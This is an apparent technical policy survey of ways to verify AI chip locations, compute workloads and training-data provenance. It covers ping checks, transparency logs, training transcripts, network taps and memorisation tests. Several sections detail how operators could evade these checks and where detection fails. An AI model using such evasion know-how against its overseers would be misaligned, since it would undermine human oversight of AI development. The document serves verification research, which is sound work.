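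This would come close to a registry for chips abroad, but with some large gaps. The clause permits the record but does not require it. The rules would not apply to chips inside the United States, so a chip could leave the country illegally without ever having been recorded. Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, would not have to use security mechanisms, though Commerce could perhaps still ask them for production records under its power to collect information. Huizenga's text also contains nothing about making the record tamper-evident. Commerce would run the database, and a company or foreign government in dispute with Commerce would have to trust that the records were accurate.

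Within a year of the law taking effect, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. It could choose any of several methods, including periodic inspections or inventories at the user's site, regular statements from a reliable company that it still controls all its chips, signals that verify a chip's location, or another reliable method. Under Huizenga's text, the law could not be read to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware to verify location.

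Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, was writing about the March 2026 committee version, but Huizenga's text uses the same word. The objection seems right about the wording. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring unpredictable visits in its regulations. It would do better still if it also required companies to commit to a list of chip IDs before learning which site or racks the inspectors will visit. A company could still hide undeclared chips but would have trouble producing declared chips it had sold.

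The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, objected in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the act. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, but never in writing, that the company could track its chips. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as workable, but a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 makes his account more believable. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres, and Nvidia confirmed that it could indicate which country a chip was in.

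On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. Reuters reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that the text included new requirements for businesses to track their chips and that the House could vote on it that week. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act was in the House's final version and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Support had grown after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China. Huizenga's amendment dates from June, so negotiators may have changed the clauses on records and inventories.

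### Pings, inspections and inventories

If the act passes, Commerce will have to decide which methods to accept. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judged them by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location checks met all four criteria. The other methods include inventory management tools, mail-in and video inspections, satellite positioning, and estimates based on the network a chip is connected to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that these fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

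Chip owners usually run the inventory tools themselves, so an owner who has sold some chips can alter the software or feed it false data. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that an owner can also stage a video inspection or generate the footage with AI.

In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the round trip puts the chip at most about 200 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. A chip in Shenzhen therefore cannot pass for one in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away, because its replies to a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles and says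 that chips need only a software update.

The check fails if the owner extracts the chip's signing key and gives it to a machine near the server. It also cannot distinguish a smuggled chip that never replies from one that is broken or switched off. A late reply may mean only that the network is slow. Pings therefore mostly give inspectors leads to follow up. CSET recommends them on this basis but warns that location checks have significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

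Pings are also more cost-effective than physical inspections. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. An inspector has to travel to each site, whereas a server can check thousands of chips every day. CSET still wants inspections to investigate suspicious results, and suggests letting companies choose their own methods at first so that Commerce can see how each performs.

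Pings and inspections can show diversion only if someone knows where the chip is supposed to be. A ping reply from Malaysia is suspicious only if the registry lists the chip somewhere else, such as Texas. CSET therefore recommends that a single body know each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner, which would amount to keeping a registry. That body could be Commerce's export control bureau, the chip designers or trusted third parties. CSET also proposes that a certified third party run the ping servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

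A tamper-evident log would protect that registry from later editing. Suppose the registry lists chip 4471 in Singapore, and on 3 May the chip stops answering the server there. Its owner claims to have moved it to Malaysia on 1 May, with permission. In an ordinary database, someone could add the transfer on 4 May and date it 1 May. In a witnessed log, a checkpoint from before 3 May must cover the transfer, or the owner has to explain why it was recorded late. If the server also logs its measurements, nobody can delete the failed ones unnoticed, including an official who wants to avoid upsetting an important company.

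An inventory tool gains less from a log, because the owner can enter false data from the beginning. But the log does prevent the owner from changing earlier entries without detection. If the owner declares on 1 March that a warehouse holds 500 chips and an inspector finds it empty on 2 March, the owner cannot secretly replace the declaration with one for 300 chips. This would not have satisfied CSET's security criterion, but it would preserve a signed false statement that the owner could less easily pass off as a mistake.

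## Recording what software and workloads the chips ran

An inspector who finds a chip in its registered data centre still can't tell from the hardware whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model that an agreement forbids. A public log can list the software that a company's servers are allowed to run, and Apple and Meta already use such logs to protect users' privacy. An inspector would learn far more from a record of the work itself, but that record would contain trade secrets and customers' messages. Researchers therefore propose giving the inspector only hashes of this record, though the approach has not yet gone beyond designs and early experiments.

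### Apple's log of server software

When an iPhone passes a request to Private Cloud Compute, the server has to decrypt the request to answer it. Outsiders would normally have no way to check a promise that the server keeps no copy. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service in 2024, describes how a public log helps:

1. Apple builds a new version of the server software and computes its measurement, which is a hash of the code.
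2. Apple enters the measurement in an append-only public log.
3. The server starts. It can load only code that Apple has signed, and nobody can add more while it runs.
4. The server sends the phone an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that contains the measurement and ties it to the server's encryption key.
5. The phone checks whether the measurement is in the log. If it is, the phone encrypts the request to that server's key. If it isn't, the phone sends the server nothing.

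If someone altered the software to copy users' requests, its measurement would change. Apple would then have to list the altered version publicly, or phones would not use it. Browsers enforce Certificate Transparency in much the same way.

The attestation has to cover the encryption key as well as the software. *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025) explains that a server could otherwise present reassuring evidence about its software while having the phone encrypt the request with someone else's key.

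Outsiders can check much of this. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, a researcher with a recent Mac can list the releases, verify that the log is consistent, download the compiled programs and run a release in a simulated server. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that checks attestations on the phone. It offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code.

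The log shows that Apple published a release, but not that the release is safe. Researchers have to examine compiled programs, and Mortensen points out that they cannot rebuild the whole system from source code and compare the hashes. Phones can use a release as soon as it is logged, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days after that to publish the programs. The published programs must match the measurement Apple already logged, which makes the delay less serious.

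Users also have to trust how Apple gives each server its keys. If Apple generated the keys badly, attestations would prove little, and the software log would not reveal the problem. Ernst & Young examined Apple's statement about its controls over this process for Apple's *SOC 3* (2026), which covers the year to April 2026. This is an ordinary audit, which a phone cannot check before sending a request.

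When Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, it applied the same transparency rules to everything from the firmware to the application code, and also kept its ledger of the hardware. It planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in the summer of 2026.

### WhatsApp's log, kept by another company

WhatsApp offers a similar service for tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone accepts software only if Cloudflare, a separate internet company, has signed and logged its hash. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025), a review that Meta commissioned, also says that Cloudflare keeps the log, so Meta cannot add an entry by itself.

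However, Meta acknowledged in October 2026 that this is a simple log without a Merkle tree. The phone receives Cloudflare's signature, but no inclusion proof under a root that other people can compare. The security firm Trail of Bits noted in its audit that the arrangement relies on one central party being honest. It also found that third parties could not reproduce the server's software image, which hindered outside review, and rated this problem high severity.

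Meta cannot delete a faulty release from an append-only log, so it publishes a list of withdrawn releases every three hours. The signature on each list expires after 24 hours, which limits how long a phone can rely on an outdated list.

Researchers can examine the programs on WhatsApp's servers, but not the AI models or the standing instructions Meta gives those models. The log contains only hashes of the models and instructions. It could show that Meta used the same model in May and June, but not what the model can do, which is what an inspector checking an AI agreement would most want to know.

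Neither company's log records what the software did. The same program can answer a harmless question or help someone plan an attack, and Apple designed its servers to keep no trace of requests. Both systems also depend on phones withholding data from software that isn't listed in the log. A developer that trains its own model on its own chips has no outside customer whose device could withhold data in this way.

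### Shavit's record of a training run

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for an inspector to check how a developer trained a model without seeing the model. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in many small steps. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the weights, whose values change with every step.

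The chip's firmware, its built-in software, would pause the chip at random moments and copy the chip's part of the weights to the developer's storage. The chip would hash the copy and either keep the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random so that the developer cannot prepare for it. In Shavit's worked example, the copying happens about once every ten days.

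The developer also keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, the training data in the order the model received it, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript that explains it. A different training run is extremely unlikely to produce the same weights, so the hash should match only one training history.

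Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original training. The inspector instead selects a few segments between saved copies of the weights. Starting from the saved weights Wᵢ, a computer repeats k training steps with the data in the transcript and obtains W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The left side is the distance between the recorded weights and the recomputed ones, and ε is a small tolerance. If a run has 100 equal segments, repeating five of them takes about 5% of the compute used for the original training.

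Shavit took this test from earlier research on proving who had trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version, and Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem. AI chips also run other heavy computations, such as climate models, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish these from the jobs it should record. Shavit therefore accepts that some chips would have to be exempt at first. To repeat the training, the inspector and developer also need a cluster that they both trust and that has no outside connection.

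### Why the hash has to come before the question

An inspector might ask what a cluster did between 2 and 3 p.m. on 5 May. If the operator has not committed to any records, it can make up a harmless account after hearing the question. If it knew the question in advance, it would need an accurate record only for that hour. But if the inspector already holds hashes of the records for every hour and then picks an hour at random, the operator needs accurate records for all the hours.

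Shavit suggests that developers could also commit to their settings and training data before a run begins. Nobody yet knows which weights the run will produce, so the developer cannot choose a false plan to fit a later snapshot. Committing this early is difficult with some forms of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because much of the data does not exist when training starts. The developer could commit to each batch of data as the model generates it, but this would give the inspector weaker evidence.

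### Logging inside FlexHEG hardware

In *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose moving the record-keeping to a dedicated device. Each AI chip would have a "guarantee processor" that monitors its work, inside an enclosure that reveals tampering.

In the simplest use of this hardware, which follows Shavit, the device stores hashes of random memory snapshots. The developer later gives auditors the snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one led to the next. Because the auditors would learn valuable secrets, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the log locked unless there is an incident, like an aircraft's flight recorder, or opening it to regulators after a delay, when the secrets are worth less.

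In a more automated version, the developer must declare each operation, and the guarantee processor checks the declaration by repeating a random part of the work. The full log would grow by about a gigabyte per second for 100,000 chips. If a rule concerns only the total amount of computation, the processors can keep a running total instead. For example, if one chip performs 3 × 10²⁰ operations and passes the result to another, which performs 2 × 10²⁰ more, the total for the second chip's result is 5 × 10²⁰.

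The total would be too low if the cluster received data that other computers had already done a lot of computation on. The device therefore logs the hash and size of incoming data so that an auditor can later confirm where the data came from.

FlexHEG could record a chip's work more directly than any outside device, but it may take years to arrive. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with FlexHEG built in would replace older chips in leading AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after work began. Adding the hardware to existing chips would be quicker. Either way, rival governments would have to be convinced that FlexHEG's guarantee processor contained no hidden flaw.

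### Hashing a cluster's traffic

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues against depending on any chip that both governments have to trust. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices. The proposed system leaves the AI chips unmodified and records the traffic on the cables that connect them to the outside world.

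When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, the question enters the cluster through a cable and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a device that copies passing traffic, hashes the packets in groups without interpreting them and sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy of the signal, so the operator can recompute the hashes from its own record of the traffic and confirm that the tap sent nothing else. The operator and the verifier both store the hashes and note when they arrived.

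The operator keeps the readable data, or the means to reproduce them exactly. It also writes a manifest of what each series of hashes covers, such as the answer to a particular request. The verifier does not have to trust the manifest, because a later check can confirm it.

That check may come months later, when the verifier selects some hashes at random. The operator brings the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside its own data centre. The operator, the verifier and at least one third party supply these computers. The computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it followed the rules, for example by using a model on an approved list. They release a result only if they agree. If every check passes, the result may be only a list of the hashes they checked.

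As long as the operator has to keep old records, the verifier can also re-examine them with better software. An operator considering a violation would therefore have to worry about tests not yet invented.

The basic design uses a plain list of signed hashes, and each side has a copy. Cankaya suggests that the taps could also sign the roots of growing Merkle trees, which would reveal whether the operator had dropped any hashes before they reached the verifier.

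### What the Oxford paper built and estimated

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a paper published by the University of Oxford, worked out the tap in more detail. It includes an example of how an operator would find the data behind a hash. A chatbot produces two answers, one of 120 tokens (words or parts of words) and one of 70. Each token leaves in its own packet, and the tap hashes 150 packets at a time:

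```
hash 1:  answer 1, tokens 1–120;  answer 2, tokens 1–30
hash 2:  answer 2, tokens 31–70;  then the answers that follow
```

If the verifier selects hash 1, the operator looks it up and retrieves both questions and the relevant parts of both answers. The evaluating computers then have to recreate all 150 packets.

Smaller groups of packets create more hashes to store, while larger ones require more work for each check. With one hash for a whole month, the evaluating computers would have to repeat a month of work. Very small groups also threaten privacy. If a packet hashed on its own contained one token and was otherwise predictable, the verifier could identify the token by hashing about 200,000 possibilities. Hashing 100 packets together prevents this.

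Cankaya and colleagues present a design and estimates, and they report running only a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips would send up to 320 gigabits per second, about 8,000 times as much, and that a year of traffic would produce at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of readable data.

Specialised hardware could probably close the gap in speed. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash 410 gigabits per second with roughly an eighth of its circuits. Similar taps are already in commercial use, and they note that the German stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic. These precedents make the individual parts plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the complete system works, and Cankaya and colleagues want security specialists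 to attack a prototype.

A tap at the edge of a cluster records only what goes in and out, not the computation inside. The verifier gains confidence about that computation gradually, as checks confirm that the declared work accounts for the cluster's traffic and computing time. Guards and inspectors must also make sure that the tapped cables are the cluster's only connection to the outside.

The Oxford design focuses on clusters that answer customers' requests. Training is harder to monitor because the chips exchange much more data with one another than with systems outside the cluster. The monitored area would have to enclose the whole training cluster, or the verifier would have to tap the cluster's much faster internal links.

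### What it takes to repeat a computation

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. To repeat the computation, the verifier needs the seed, the starting number from which the computer generated its random choices. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the computer makes the same choices.

The probabilities may still differ slightly, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

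```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

The order of arithmetic operations can depend on the type of chip, the low-level programs it runs (called kernels), and the other requests in the same batch. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token then follows from a different text, so the new answer may look nothing like the recorded one.

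One remedy is to tolerate small differences, as Shavit's ε does for training. The tolerance must be wide enough to allow rounding errors but narrow enough to reject different work. The alternative is to make the computation exactly repeatable. Cankaya and colleagues report that many fast systems for running models already give identical results when the hardware, kernels and batch size stay the same. They also report that DeepSeek has released kernels whose results do not depend on the batch, apparently with little loss of speed.

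Repeating a computation exactly requires more record-keeping than repeating it approximately. The operator has to log the random seeds, the kernel versions, the contents of each batch and how it divided the work among chips. The verifier needs identical hardware, or software that imitates it precisely. Exact repetition still seems better for an agreement between rivals, who could keep arguing about whether an approximate result was close enough.

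The machine that repeats the work does not have to be trustworthy. In Cankaya's design, a small, secure computer gives it the inputs but withholds the answer the operator recorded. The machine can match that answer only by doing the computation, and the secure computer compares the two answers.

### When a fault looks like a violation

Even when a workload can be repeated exactly, faulty hardware can make an honest operator fail the check. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a chip's memory, and the cluster's output will then differ from the verifier's. A single wrong bit in a stored file likewise changes its hash. As Cankaya points out, the verifier cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether cheating, a hardware error or a bug in the checking software caused it.

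| What went wrong | What the check finds | What could help to explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A disk error changed the operator's stored data | The data do not match the hash | An intact copy that does match |
| A chip made an error while producing an answer | The data match the hash, but repeating the work gives a different answer | Repeated runs that agree with one another, and the chip's own error reports |
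| The operator recorded the wrong kernel version | The data match the hash, but repeating the work gives a different answer | A run with the right version that reproduces the answer |
| One evaluating computer has a bug | The computers disagree | Test cases with known answers |

Disk errors are the easiest to deal with. The operator has its own copy of the hashes, so it can check its stored data regularly and repair it from a backup before the verifier asks for it. In Cankaya's design, an operator that cannot produce data matching the hashes fails the check outright. If repeating the work gives a different answer, or the evaluating computers produce different results, an investigation follows.

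Large clusters have faults every day. Meta recorded 419 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or about one for every 50,000 hours of chip time. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 200,000 chips would have about 96 failures a day at that rate. Some of these would cut off an answer halfway, leaving the verifier with an incomplete record. The rate comes from training, so it is only a rough guide to clusters that serve customers.

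The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every such fault as a violation, but the checks would deter nobody if the operator could blame every mismatch on hardware. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are normal, and to agree on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends with a finding of error or cheating. The overconfident claims about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction show the danger of acting on ambiguous technical evidence. The working paper does not specify what the investigation would involve, and those terms may be harder to negotiate than the taps.

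The log could supply some of the evidence if the operator commits a report of each fault within minutes, before it knows which hashes the verifier will select. Such a report is more credible than an explanation offered after a failed check. The verifier would still have to compare the number of reported faults with the normal rate, because the reports are the operator's own statements.

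## Recording how data is changed on its way into a model

An inspector who repeats part of a training run can check what the chips did with the data they received, but not how the developer prepared that data. Text from the web passes through several programs before a model learns from it, and each can drop, alter or add documents. If a developer has promised to leave out articles on making pathogens, the inspector needs evidence from the filtering step, which may have finished months before training began.

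### One entry for each step

The basic entry describes one run of one program:

```
step:       filter
input:      hash of the dataset that went in
code:       hash of the program and its settings
output:     hash of the dataset that came out
run by:     data team, 4 March, 14:10
parent:     hash of the entry that produced the input
signature:  made with the developer's key
```

The log entry should include the settings because the same filter might remove 5% of the documents at one threshold and half at another.

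Suppose a developer builds a small language model from crawled web pages and a licensed news archive.

| Entry | Step | Input | Output | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Collect web pages | Websites | Dataset A | 10 million documents |
| E2 | Import the news archive | Publisher's files | Dataset B | 2 million documents |
| E3 | Remove duplicates | A and B | Dataset C | 8 million documents |
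| E4 | Filter | C | Dataset D | 6 million documents |
| E5 | Tokenise (split the text into tokens) | D | Dataset E | 5 billion tokens |
| E6 | Train | E | Model weights | One model |

E3 has two parents, so the entries form a graph instead of a chain. A customer who downloads the model can hash the weights, find that hash as the output of E6, and follow the parents back to E1 and E2. If the news archive turns out to contain stolen material, the developer can also search forward from E2 for every dataset and model that descends from it. The developer would need to run the same search to handle a request to delete personal data.

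As in a hash chain, changing E2 would alter every entry that descends from it, so a customer who saved the hash of E6 would notice.

Each entry is still only the developer's statement, though some are easy to check. An inspector who has dataset C and the filter can run the filter again and compare the hash of the result with the hash of D. This works only if the filter gives exactly the same output every time. The developer therefore has to record any random seed and sort the documents before hashing them, since a program running on many machines may write its results in a different order each time.

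Sampling saves work when checking a filter, because a filter usually judges each document on its own. If the declared filter would have rejected 1% of the documents in D, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Removing duplicates is harder to spot-check, because whether a document is a duplicate depends on all the others.

### Hashing a dataset as a tree

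Changing one character in a dataset flips about half of the 256 bits in its SHA-256 hash. This stops a cheat from adjusting a file little by little until it matches a given hash. But it also means that the hashes of two datasets can't show whether the datasets differ by one comma or share nothing.

A developer can avoid this by making the dataset its own Merkle tree, with one document per leaf and the root recorded in the log entry as the dataset's hash. Changing a document then changes only its leaf and the nodes above it. The developer can also use at most 23 hashes, or 736 bytes, to prove that one document is in dataset D, while salts keep the other six million documents private.

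A newspaper may want proof that its article is not in the dataset. An ordinary Merkle tree cannot provide this, because the article could be at any position. In their 2025 work on machine-learning supply chains, Meiklejohn and colleagues solve this by using a document's content to determine its place in the tree. The developer computes the place with a verifiable random function, a keyed function whose results look random to outsiders but come with a proof that the developer computed them correctly.

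Suppose the article's place in the tree is 0110. The developer shows that the branch starting with 01 has only two parts, one for places starting with 010 and one for the single place 0111. Neither can contain 0110, so the article is not in the tree. The newspaper sees a few hashes and learns nothing about the other documents.

Meiklejohn and colleagues committed to 100 million entries in 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds. The main weakness is that a proof covers only exact copies. A developer who holds an article with a different headline can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Hashing each paragraph separately, after removing differences in spacing and punctuation, would catch more copies but not paraphrases.

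### What the crawler found at the door

Publishers often care most about the first entry in the pipeline. Many of them state in a file on their website whether AI developers may use their pages, but they currently have no way to check whether a crawler read the file. In *Verifiable Compliance Records for AI Usage Preferences*, Reilly (2026) proposes that the crawler record the hash of each page, the hash of the file that stated the preference, and the use the crawler's operator assigned to the page. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF and has no formal standing as a standard.

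At least once a day, the operator would sort these records by website and build a Merkle tree from them. A newspaper could request all the records about its site, plus the records just before and after them, which show that the operator left out none of the records in between. If the newspaper has kept old copies of its preference file, it could also check whether the crawler recorded the right version.

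Reilly concedes that an operator can write a false record or none. A newspaper can detect a missing record if the crawler signs its requests and the newspaper keeps its server logs. The draft does not cover what happens after collection, so a page recorded as "search" could still end up in a training set.

### Software that writes the entries

Engineers who have to write entries by hand will forget some. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe a system from Intel Labs that writes them automatically. A program called an attestation client runs beside each step of the pipeline:

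1. The client hashes every dataset or model that enters the step and asks a verification service to check it against the expected hash and its earlier entries.
2. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that shields a program from other software on the machine, including the owner's.
3. The client records the code, the settings and the changes to the data or weights.
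4. It adds the hash of each input's entry and signs the record with a key created inside the protected environment.
5. It sends the record to a Merkle log, which checks the signature before accepting it.

The records use a format from C2PA, a standard first developed to show where photographs and videos came from. Spoczynski and colleagues tried the system while adapting two models, an older language model called BERT and one that ranks search results. Training slowed by less than 8%, mostly because of writing the records. The researchers call these tests preliminary, and both models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

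An Atlas entry is stronger evidence than a developer's own note because the protected environment lets the hardware attest to the code that ran. This protection covered the main processor better than the AI chips, for which Spoczynski and colleagues found support still lacking. Apple's later use of attested Nvidia chips suggests that this gap is closing. Atlas also relies on the log's operator being honest, so a log shared between rivals would still need witnesses.

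### Following one patient's record through training

Atlas tracks whole datasets. Chen and colleagues, whose blockchain anchoring was mentioned earlier, built a system called FG-Trac that tracks individual items. It records whether an item was used for training or testing, when the model used it, and how much it influenced the model's answers about other items.

The influence score compares the directions in which two items push the model's weights. At each saved checkpoint c, FG-Trac computes the gradient of the loss for both items, which is the direction of change that would most increase the model's error on each. It multiplies the two gradients together and adds up the results:

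influence of item j on item i = Σ ∇ℓ(θ_c, i) · ∇ℓ(θ_c, j),

where θ_c stands for the weights at checkpoint c and ℓ for the error. A positive score means that learning from j also helped with i. In a test on small photographs, one picture of a deer scored between 8.85 and 12.14 for its influence on other deer, and about −1.6 for frogs, cats and horses.

Logging slowed training on the photographs by less than 2%. On two datasets of brain scans, it made each pass through the data 2.5 and 2.9 times slower. The log for 60,000 photographs reached 1.2 gigabytes after 100 passes, more than six times the size of the uncompressed images. The extra time and storage seem easier to justify for scans of a few hundred patients than for billions of web pages.

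A patient in the brain-scan study could use the log to see when the model last used their scan and to confirm that nobody had altered that record since its root went onto the blockchain. The influence score is still an estimate, and the log preserves it even if it is wrong. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that FG-Trac does not stop an operator from switching off logging before training on embarrassing data.

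### Signing the finished model

At the end of the pipeline, someone uploads the weights to a website such as Hugging Face, where others download them. The website, or a thief with the publisher's password, could replace them. Meiklejohn and colleagues built a tool that protects against this with Sigstore, a system for signing open-source software:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a Google account.
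2. Sigstore issues a certificate, typically valid for about ten minutes, that links a new signing key to the account.
3. The publisher signs the hash of the model and sends the signature to Rekor, Sigstore's public Merkle log.
4. Rekor returns an inclusion proof, which the publisher posts beside the model. The publisher no longer needs the key.

Anyone who downloads the model can check the signature and the proof. The publisher can watch the log for signatures it never made, much as Google watches for false certificates.

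Nearly all the work is hashing. The files for Llama 3.1 405B, about 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors, while those for the 8B version took 1.5 seconds. Convenience may matter more than speed, since fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used an older signing option that required publishers to manage their own keys.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) also has a project for signing models. Spoczynski and colleagues regard it as a building block for systems like theirs, because a signature identifies a model's publisher but not the data used to train it. To link the signature to that data, the signed hash has to match the output hash in the training entry (E6 in the example). If the developer continued training the model outside the logged pipeline, the hashes will differ.

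### Recording who approved what

Hashes also don't record human decisions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the chatbot gave the advice and who approved that version for customers. At many companies, this information is scattered across emails, configuration files and several software tools.

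Their architecture records technical events and decisions in the same log. Small programs report events such as the start of training or a change in the chatbot's instructions. Managers enter approvals, exceptions to the usual rules, and formal statements, for example that the company has a licence for a dataset. Every entry identifies the model, dataset and deployment it concerns, so an investigator can retrieve the history of one model. A company that wants to keep its entries private can give its customers signed references to them instead.

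Ojewale and colleagues published a small Python library that adds such logging to a common training program with a few lines of code. It stores the entries as a hash chain in an ordinary file. They write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has altered it or cut it short, but as with any hash chain, this is true only if someone outside the company has kept the latest hash. They suggest anchoring the log with an outside service, which a company that expects a dispute should treat as essential.

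### The gap between the dataset and the model

Even if every entry from E1 to E5 is true and independently checked, the developer can train on dataset E plus a million stolen documents and list only E in entry E6. The hashes of E and the weights would both be correct, but no mathematical relation between them shows that E produced the weights. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept this limit. Their proofs that an article is or is not in a dataset mean little unless something else shows that the developer trained on that dataset.

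In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) kept Shavit's training transcript and the practice of repeating segments of the training run. They added two checks that need less computation and cover the whole run.

One check stops the developer from inventing a convenient history. Without it, a developer could claim that training started from "random" weights that happened to be almost identical to the final ones, or could craft fake documents that push the weights in the required direction. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the random seed from the data:

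s = H(H(d₁) || H(d₂) || … || H(dₐ) || r),

where d₁ to dₐ are the documents and r is a number the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one letter in one document gives a different seed, and the whole order changes with it. A forger cannot craft a document for a particular moment in training, because its place is unknown until all the documents are final. The hashes could also form a Merkle tree, so a root already in the log could supply the seed.

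The other check relies on a habit of language models. Just after a model has trained on a document, it predicts that document slightly better than similar text it has never seen. Choi and colleagues measure the difference as

memorisation of d = average error on unseen documents − error on d.

If the average error on unseen text is 3.2 and the error on a document falls from 3.2 to 3.0 after training, the document's memorisation rises from 0 to 0.2. It then fades as training continues. The inspector can test a few documents from each segment and see whether memorisation jumps at the checkpoint expected from the transcript.

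The same measure puts an upper bound on how much of a segment the developer could have skipped. Suppose 10% of unseen documents show a change in memorisation below some low threshold, but only 4% of the documents in the segment do. Skipped documents behave like unseen ones, so at most 4/10, or 40%, of the segment could have been skipped. A higher ratio is a reason to repeat that segment.

### What the tests caught

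Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens and saved its weights 18 times during the run. They then simulated four kinds of cheating.

| What the developer does | Memorisation test on a sample | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joins the start of one run to the end of another | Memory of the earlier data stops abruptly | The weights jump |
| Invents checkpoints by averaging two real ones | The expected pattern is missing | None needed |
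| Adds undeclared data to a segment | Finds nothing | The weights jump, and repeating the segment gives a different result |
| Skips declared data | Flags segments with as little as 5% missing | Repeating the segment would confirm it |

The new checks required about 1.3% of the computing power used for training, not counting any repeated segments. They also looked promising on Pythia, a family of public models, where the memorisation effect was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training.

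Undeclared data is the most important case for AI governance, and the protocol handles it worst. The inspector cannot test whether a model has memorised documents that nobody has mentioned. In the experiments, the jump in weights revealed an extra 50% of similar text, or an extra 5% of computer code, in a single segment. A modest amount of data spread over a few segments would escape detection. Repeating the training for two of 18 segments, chosen at random, would find a single bad one only one time in nine. Choi and colleagues say that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations or hidden backdoors, both of which may need only a little data. Presumably it could not detect a few hundred papers on pathogens either.

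The inspector also has to see the developer's data, weights and code, unless the two sides share a secure computer cluster. The protocol doesn't work for reinforcement learning, because the seed requires all the data in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed both limitations, along with the problem of proving that a developer did not use a given dataset.

### Exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs

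Later work either makes training easier to repeat or tries to avoid repeating it. *OPEN-1B* (2026), from the company Gensyn, describes a training run in which anyone can repeat any step on ordinary hardware and get exactly the same bits. Gensyn did this by fixing the order of everything whose order normally varies, including the additions inside each chip and the messages between machines. No single auditor can afford to repeat the whole run, so many auditors each check some of the steps.

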